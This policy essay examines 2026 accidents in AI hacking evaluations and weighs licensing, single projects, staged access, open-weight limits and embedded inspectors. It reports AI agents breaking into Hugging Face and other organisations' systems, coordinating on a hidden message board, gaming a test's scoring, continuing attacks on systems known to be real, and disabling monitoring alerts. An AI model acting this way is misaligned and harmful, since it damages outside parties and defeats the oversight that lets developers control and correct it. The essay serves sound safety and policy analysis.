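A handful of American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and a few Chinese companies develop the most capable models. Cost and scarce skills keep others out more than licensing does. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues, working with the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of training the most computing-intensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that pace, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion each by 2027. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing the well-known models that the team examined in detail.

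Far more people use and adapt AI models than build frontier ones. Nvidia's chief executive says more than 18 million developers, researchers and creators use Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data (Exame, *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA*, 2026). Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face.

Companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports. The model that did most to cause the year's best-known accident was also available only to OpenAI, so stricter limits on customers would not have prevented the accident.

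### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills before release to decide what safeguards they need. One test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Dubach, writing on a personal website, gives the dates that Hugging Face recorded.

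| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents in a shared system |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet; an OpenAI team notices such access, and the messages, late that month |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | Agents cause an outage; OpenAI rebuilds the system, but agents are back on the internet by 8 July |
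| 9 July | Agents take control of a computer outside OpenAI |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports the attack |
| 19–20 July | An OpenAI alert leads staff to the agents, and they make the connection with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI ran the tests, and its own account describes several organisational failures. The company had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it did not use them in these tests. It also left out safeguards that it applies to customers' versions, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The team that noticed the messages in May did not get the warning to the managers who handled the July outage. Those managers repaired the system without understanding what the agents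 had been using it for. Similarly, the warning from Davis-Besse did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

The tasks and the scoring probably encouraged the agents to cheat. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

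Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, and two co-authors also found that an agent that could not solve a task received the same failing score whether it admitted this or OpenAI caught it cheating (Financiarul, *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*). With no extra penalty for being caught, even a small chance of cheating successfully makes cheating the better strategy. OpenAI found that an earlier training run had rewarded agents for similar behaviour.

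Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and stopped it without OpenAI's help, KQED reports. It recorded more than 17,000 events but could not tell which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI writes that its own alert led it to the agents. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued the company in November, writes in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI has claimed it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In either version, Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI disclosed the incident ten days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems and eight weeks after an agent first reached the internet.

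The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports Hugging Face's statement that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to the hacking tests. The agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

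OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. But the company had used lessons from the incident to make those monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well they would detect new kinds.

Three outsiders also investigated: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make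 the scoring program accept it. OpenAI says the effort was pointless because its scoring program did not make the check the agents were trying to satisfy.

The investigators used AI agents to help read an enormous volume of records, which were missing some activity. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including which training runs reinforced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, far longer than six days.

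### Tests run by a contractor

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, the first in April, Claude broke into the systems of three organisations.

Anthropic was responsible for the tests, but a contractor, Irregular, provided the test environment. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines had internet access that neither knew about. Claude treated real companies as part of the exercise because its instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The three incidents involved different versions of Claude.

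| Model | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data | Continued in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 (one run) | Published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

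Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the logs during the tests could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It began its review on 23 July, contacted the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July, about three months after the first incident. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. By contrast, automatic security checks at the software registry where Mythos 5 published its malicious package removed it after about an hour.

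Irregular also ran the tests in which models from Meta and Google reached outside systems. In the weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, Meta acknowledged that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. These cases add two developers to the list, but not two independent test environments.

Government testers had an accident too. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The accident makes it harder to blame such accidents entirely on commercial pressure, since the institute does not sell AI models.

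### The Australian portal and the California lawsuit

The Australian case involved a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California's lawsuit alleges OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. California attributes this and other incidents to inadequate safeguards and monitoring during OpenAI's tests. It also alleges that OpenAI and third parties identified the other attacks only after the one on Hugging Face. If so, the access to Australian data went unrecognised for at least about two weeks, and perhaps much longer. OpenAI would also have missed a chance to discover, before the Hugging Face attack, that its agents were reaching outside systems.

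Bonta filed the lawsuit on 16 November. It alleges that OpenAI told his investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although the company had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. An agent can be out of control without breaking into another organisation, so the figure of 80 is not a count of successful attacks. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

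One of the alleged incidents happened on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent escaped from its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, much faster than before July, when warnings were missed for weeks. But the alert did not automatically stop the run, which continued for another two hours before people stepped in.

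In early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is a serious weakness because monitoring is central to the company's plans for preventing another incident.

### What the accidents have in common

Lack of technical expertise explains little in these cases. OpenAI's staff knew how to build monitors, and Anthropic's knew how to check a network connection. OpenAI's main organisational failure was that one team did not pass on what it had seen. In Anthropic's case, two organisations shared a task, and neither made sure the other had done its part. The damaged pipes at Pirbright went unrepaired for similar reasons.

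The intrusion at Hugging Face and the Anthropic incidents also happened during tests meant to make the models safer. Chernobyl's reactor exploded during a safety test too. Developers remove safeguards from a model to find out what it can do, so these tests need stronger barriers than ordinary use does. In these cases the barriers were weaker than the developers thought.

The evidence that haste caused the accidents is much weaker than the evidence for poor configuration and poor communication. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and Financiarul, drawing on *Fortune*, describes an industry in which security checks compete with launch deadlines. Both claims are plausible, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic attributes a particular mistake to a deadline in its account.

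Having several developers offers less protection against accidents when they all depend on the same tester. Anthropic, Meta and Google are competitors, but a mistake by Irregular, the contractor they share, could affect all three. At Anthropic alone, one misunderstanding about internet access led to three incidents with three different models.

Victims cannot be relied on to detect these accidents. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs. Public disclosure was more useful. Hugging Face published its report on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. OpenAI then published its account, and Anthropic started its review two days after that. Without these disclosures, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find its own incidents.

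For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic also left its contractors' conversations with its models without the filters that are meant to stop the models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The lapse affected 133 million conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Were these ordinary security lapses?

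Some of those involved think these accidents came from familiar mistakes rather than a new kind of danger. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. The models had used basic techniques against poorly protected systems. One of the outside computers that OpenAI's agents took over was also easy to reach. A customer of the cloud company Modal had left a service open to anyone on the internet, according to Modal's technology chief, quoted in Willison (2026). Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction.

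A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). If the accidents were ordinary lapses, the remedies are routine: checking the network, switching on the monitors and passing on warnings.

But an ordinary misconfigured computer does no harm until someone exploits it, whereas here the agents found the openings themselves. OpenAI's agents also told one another about the openings, and when OpenAI closed one route to the internet, they found another. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognising that the company's systems were real. Anthropic has since become less reassuring about its own incidents, admitting in a later assessment that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

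An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. The attack showed that hundreds of agents could work together towards something nobody had asked for, but it cannot show how many warnings will come before a much worse accident.

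The two interpretations are compatible, because they explain different parts of the accidents. Ordinary lapses explain how the agents could reach outside systems, and the models' training helps explain what they did next. After the attack, OpenAI repeated its hacking test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT customers. With these in place, the models' tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that existing safeguards could have prevented much of the harm, but also that the models had a dangerous tendency without them.

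Under the same conditions, some of OpenAI's agents read the message board, described the activity as unethical and declined to take part.

### Why there is no accident rate

Of these investigations, only Anthropic's review reports how many tests it covered, so it is the only one from which an accident rate can be calculated. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But four of the six attacked the same company in the same exercise, so they were not independent. Counting those four as one incident leaves three incidents, or one in 47,000. Even if those three were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 16,000 and one in 230,000. Anthropic also selected runs in which internet access was possible, across different models and test environments. The rate for a particular model in a badly configured test could be far higher.

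OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control cannot be compared with Anthropic's three incidents. At Anthropic's rate of one incident per 47,000 runs, about 3.8 million runs would be expected to produce 80, but the number of comparable tests at OpenAI isn't public. The two companies also counted different things. Anthropic looked for unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, while OpenAI's figure includes incidents without such access.

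Public databases don't solve this problem. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers all three of Anthropic's breaches in one entry in a database of AI incidents. The same breaches could be counted as one event, three organisations, six test runs or the 15 systems that ran the malicious software. After Anthropic's report, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Later disclosures have strengthened the case for a pattern, but they do not give a rate. Financiarul cites more than 100 incidents across the leading laboratories, also without the number of tests.

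The large companies run the most capable models, so their accident record does not show that they are more careless than smaller developers. A weaker model might never have escaped the same badly configured test. The large companies may also find more accidents because they have the money and records to look for them.

Accidents among users of open-weight models are much harder to find, because the developer may have no record of what a model did on a user's computer. When Hugging Face first reported the July attack, it had records of thousands of actions but still did not know whose agents were responsible. If the agents had belonged to someone privately running an open-weight model, the attack might have remained unexplained, and nobody could have counted it as an accident.

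## Would restricting frontier AI development to fewer, vetted developers reduce accidents?

Nobody has comparable accident rates for AI developers, so past accidents can't show whether vetted developers are safer than others. The case for restriction therefore depends on how a rule would work in practice and whether it would have prevented accidents like the intrusion at Hugging Face.

People who want to restrict frontier AI have proposed four different policies. Governments could license developers, gather frontier work in a single project, reserve the most powerful models for vetted users, or limit the release of open weights. The first two restrict development, while the last two restrict what happens to a model once it exists.

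### Licensing developers

Supporters of licensing argue that companies that could lose their permission to operate have a strong reason to be careful, and that those without basic competence should never start. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a detailed recent proposal, the National AI Charter Act, a framework that Jayapal released in October 2026. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would last ten years. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors could order a shutdown. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the plan and pointed out that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms.

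Licensing does not have to lead to concentration. Jayapal's framework would bar companies from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, which could increase the number of organisations.

A licence is meant to prevent accidents caused by incompetence or carelessness. The main objection is that the companies behind the 2026 accidents would probably be among the first to get a licence. A lack of technical skill played little part in those accidents, so an entrance test would not have kept the companies out. Supporters can reply that a licence's conditions matter more than the test. A regulator could require working monitors and a tested barrier around every hacking exercise, and could withdraw the licence of a company that neglected them.

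That is a good reply, and it fits Hausman's explanation of why reactors became safer after utilities sold them: an unsafe plant loses money when a strong regulator can close it. But then the benefit comes from inspection and the threat of closure, and a government can use both without excluding newcomers. Exclusion reduces accidents further only if the excluded developers would have been more dangerous than the licensed ones, and there is no good evidence on that. Under Jayapal's framework, a company's market value determines who approves its charter, but market value doesn't measure how careful the company is.

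Federal policy has so far moved away from restricting who can develop frontier AI. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Some members of Congress want the federal government to approve models instead of developers. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a developer could not sell an advanced system across state lines until the system met federal safety criteria, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) explains. Others, led by Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, would stop all frontier training until a new federal department had written safety rules.

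### A single project

A single project would end the race between the developers it replaced. In Gan's model, a sole developer moves as slowly as several laboratories under a common rule. A single project would also remove the need for competitors to repeat each other's dangerous tests, and inspectors would have fewer sites to visit.

No government has restricted frontier AI development to vetted developers, but the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the US could lead to such a restriction. It would require the Energy Department to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, notes in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the options include licensing and even nationalisation.

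One objection to a national project is that it ends the race in only one country and may alarm others into speeding up. An international project would avoid this if the leading countries joined, but they have not yet agreed even on much weaker commitments. In November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration called the Paris call for AI safety and security. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports. The signatories declared that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone.

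A more serious objection, where accidents are concerned, is that a single project removes the other organisations that might notice its mistakes. Anthropic found its own break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure, and a sole developer working in secret would have had no such prompt. Supporters can answer that the project could run several separate teams and admit outside inspectors, but its leaders would have to choose to do so and keep choosing it when the inspectors became inconvenient. The Soviet reactor programme, for example, had no independent regulator before Chernobyl.

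Concentration could also give a few people unchecked power. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, accepts that AI poses real security risks, but warns in *Locked Down* that careless state control could put the technology in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. He favours security measures that also distribute some of the power. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also advises against a regulatory system that could concentrate power in a small set of companies. Much of this danger is deliberate abuse rather than accident, but people who answer to nobody can also ignore a warning or conceal a failure, as the officers at Sverdlovsk did.

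### Staged access for vetted users

A developer can release a powerful model to a small group of trusted users before everyone else. These users can find its faults while few people depend on it, and they can use it to repair software before attackers have anything as good. If a dangerous fault appears once in 10,000 uses, testers who use the model 100,000 times would encounter it about 10 times, while a public that used it 100 million times would encounter it about 10,000 times.

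The United States relied mainly on this kind of restriction in 2026. In early June the White House issued an order asking developers for early access to their models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The government then developed a security risk review, to which companies submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that officials did not plan to publish the details and that cheaper AI software would be exempt.

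The review is officially voluntary, but the government seems to have put real pressure on companies. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation claimed that the administration was regularly preventing releases on criteria it had not specified (ARI, 2026). The group wants legislation, so it has a reason to stress the faults of the informal system. But *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, an article republished in July by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, also mentions White House clampdowns on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

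Other restrictions that year included a temporary one on Anthropic's Fable and limited access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it reserved the model's full hacking functions for a small group of testers, and the public version refused advanced hacking requests. Like the White House review, all three restricted only the use of models, so a company could still train a model and test it internally without limit.

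That is also the main objection to staged access as a way to prevent accidents. The Hugging Face intrusion began in an internal test. Staged access limits customers, so it doesn't protect outsiders from a developer's own tests, and a longer wait before release gives the developer more time to run them. Supporters can fairly reply that accidents among customers also matter, and that lists of laboratory incidents leave most of them out.

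The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, has the same gap. It would let the Homeland Security Department order the most powerful systems slowed or shut down. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in such a test, with an unreleased model.

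### Limits on open-weight release

A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct a fault, watch for dangerous behaviour or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies that other people have downloaded. Limiting open-weight release is meant to reduce the harm from faults discovered too late to correct, and to keep capable agents where someone can monitor them.

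Opponents object that open weights let independent researchers study a model without the developer's permission, so a ban would remove some of the people most likely to find its faults. They add that a national rule does not bind foreign developers. Supporters reply that the limit could apply only to the most dangerous models, and that trusted researchers could study those under supervision. That would preserve some of the scrutiny but exclude researchers who lack approval, much as nuclear weapons plants rely on cleared inspectors.

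How long any restriction can remain effective depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months, though the gap may have changed since. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi reported that its open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The leading closed model at the time, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. A difference in scores does not convert directly into months, and a model can trail by more or less in hacking or biology than it does overall.

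If open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months, vetting a closed model's users keeps its abilities out of general circulation for about that long. A 30-day delay before the closed model's release would use up a third of that lead, unless the open-weight developers were learning from the closed model and had to wait too. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write its rules, which is about as long as the whole lead. A short delay can still be valuable if people use it to repair software that the next open-weight model could attack, but it does little about hazards that nobody can fix in that time.

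A national limit on open weights would lengthen the delay only if the best open-weight models came from the country imposing it. An American rule, for example, could not stop Xiaomi from releasing open weights. Leicht expects that, without intervention, today's frontier risks will eventually come from open models on ordinary people's computers.

### More inspectors instead of fewer developers

Governments could let more people inspect AI developers instead of limiting how many developers there are. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Embedded evaluators can see decisions while there is still time to change them, unlike investigators who arrive after an accident. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days at OpenAI, weeks after it happened.

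The evaluators' independence depends on who chooses them, who pays them and what happens when they object. If a company can end the arrangement at will, evaluators who want to keep the work have a reason to soften their criticism. If they need the company's permission to publish, the company can stop them from warning the public about a fault they find.

The companies in the White House accord have promised the right controls for the accidents of 2026, but their external audits have the same weakness, because each company will hire its own auditor. The heads of six companies signed the accord in September, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's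 *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they also promised controls to stop models from entering other systems in unexpected ways.

In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent, in a letter published by ARI (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would partly do this. A new official in the Commerce Department would license the assessors, and the largest developers would have to retain one permanently, with access to unredacted material. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations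 would have to report incidents, and one with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a yearly audit.

Permanent assessment is much more useful than a yearly audit. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet 46 days before they entered Hugging Face's systems. A single audit on a random day of the year would have had about a 13 percent chance of falling within that period. A permanent assessor could have asked why the monitors were off, but might not have thought to ask.

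The timing of inspection also matters, because an audit just before release comes too late to prevent an accident during training. Sen. Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 calls for independent audits before a model's release as well as continuous testing, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. In November, experts advising California's governor recommended independent verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). California had already passed laws to create independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors.

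*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) would place federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, to check safeguards while models are still under development. Because the government would employ the examiners, a company could not dismiss them for an unwelcome finding. Federal agencies would also sort models into hazard levels, based on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels, and set the safeguards for each. Contractors supplying AI for high-risk military and intelligence work could be liable if they knowingly concealed serious risks. The framework has no named sponsor or bill number. It is separate from the SAFE AI Act, for which Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November.

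| Proposal | Power over development | Outside scrutiny | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Charter Act | No work without a charter | Federal testing and inspectors | Framework only |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Pause on advanced AI, ban on superintelligence | New federal department | In House and Senate committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency slowdown or shutdown | Incident reports | In House committee |
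| FRONTIER Act | Emergency suspension | Licensed assessors, audits, incident reports | In House committee; Trahan is revising it |
| SAFE AI Act | Emergency power to stop dangerous models | Outside checks, incident reports | Outline only |
| *A Safety and Security Framework* | None stated | Embedded federal examiners | No named sponsor or bill |

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not accepted Trahan's changes by 1 December. Any of these bills that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

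Developers have an interest in how strong these powers are, and Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill. It would require registered outside evaluators to report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The law firm Baker Botts observes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no accident disclosed so far has done that much harm. A near miss could still justify action if it pointed to a larger danger, but a judge would have to agree about the size of that danger.

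Inspectors depend on people inside a company telling them where to look. Anthropic's draft would protect whistleblowers, and so would the House draft that the FRONTIER Act grew from, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists proposes rewards for outsiders who find flaws in AI systems and legal protection for researchers who test them. The experience of curl's developers suggests that such a scheme also needs people to sort the reports.

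Who receives incident reports can affect whether people file them. American pilots would not send theirs to an agency that could punish them. The FRONTIER Act would impose fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the official who licensed the assessors would also receive the companies' incident reports. Fines make sense for a company that conceals an accident, but an engineer who wants to report a colleague's mistake, or their own, would probably trust a separate body with no power to punish.

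### Do the lessons of older fields apply?

Licensing and selection worked best in the older fields when several conditions held. Frontier AI meets few of them fully.

**Stable procedures.** Airline pilots learn procedures that will still be correct next year. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a safeguard that worked on one model may not work on the next. A Semafor article compares frontier AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and research to become safe. Some relevant procedures are much more settled, though. Engineers have known for decades how to disconnect a computer from the internet, and a regulator could already require developers to prove they have done so.

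**Fast feedback.** Surgeons usually learn within weeks whether a patient has survived. AI developers sometimes get feedback even faster. In September, OpenAI detected an escaped agent within minutes. But Anthropic took about three months to discover its first break-in, because nobody was looking. The effects of training, such as the cheating by OpenAI's agents, can take even longer to appear.

**Measurable competence.** Licensing depends on a test that can identify safer developers. Semafor's writer sees little prospect of truly certifying any AI model as safe, partly because safety evaluations depend on knowledge from past mistakes. Accident records are not yet large enough to compare developers either. Anthropic's rate was about one incident per 47,000 test runs. A regulator would need about two million comparable runs from each developer to distinguish that rate from one half as high,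 some 15 times as many as Anthropic reviewed. (This assumes independent incidents and an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.) Until that much data is available, a regulator can check whether a developer follows specific precautions, but not whether it is safer overall.

**Separable hazards.** Nuclear plants can keep uranium in narrow vessels, and laboratories can keep the Ebola virus in a sealed room. A general-purpose model's dangerous abilities are harder to separate from its useful ones, since much of the skill it needs to repair software also helps it break into software. A developer can block some functions for the public, as OpenAI did with Astra, but the abilities remain in the model and its testers switch the safeguards off. Hazard levels modelled on biosafety levels are also hard to apply, because developers have to choose precautions for a new model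 before they know what it can do, whereas biologists assign a known microbe to a risk group by the disease it has caused.

**Independent inspection.** Regulators can shut down nuclear operators and airlines, and separate investigators examine air accidents. Outside checks on frontier developers have mostly been voluntary. AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* reports that only participating companies will know the details of the White House's review, so outsiders cannot judge how strict it is. Lawmakers could meet this condition sooner than the others, because it requires legal authority and money more than new science. Finding enough inspectors would be harder, since the people who understand frontier models mostly work for the companies. If only a few firms are licensed to inspect, one blind spot could affect every developer, as it could when several developers used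 the same testing contractor.

Closing some developers might not reduce the total amount of frontier AI development much, because the remaining companies would probably buy much of the computing power and hire many of the staff, unless a rule also limited how much they could do. The number of American biodefence laboratories grew while the vetting of their staff became stricter. The cost of the largest AI training runs grows about 2.4-fold a year. If accidents grew in proportion to that cost, a rule that halved the number of accidents per dollar would be offset in less than ten months, when accidents would return to their original number.

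Some proposals would limit frontier development no matter who does it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would halt the training and modification of any system above 10^25 computing operations until the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules. That threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, and the pause would apply to all developers, however careful. California's advisers recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Such limits would prevent some accidents even if nobody could tell good developers from bad ones. But work may continue in other countries or in projects just below the threshold. A pause would also stop some research that could make later models safer, unless lawmakers exempted it.
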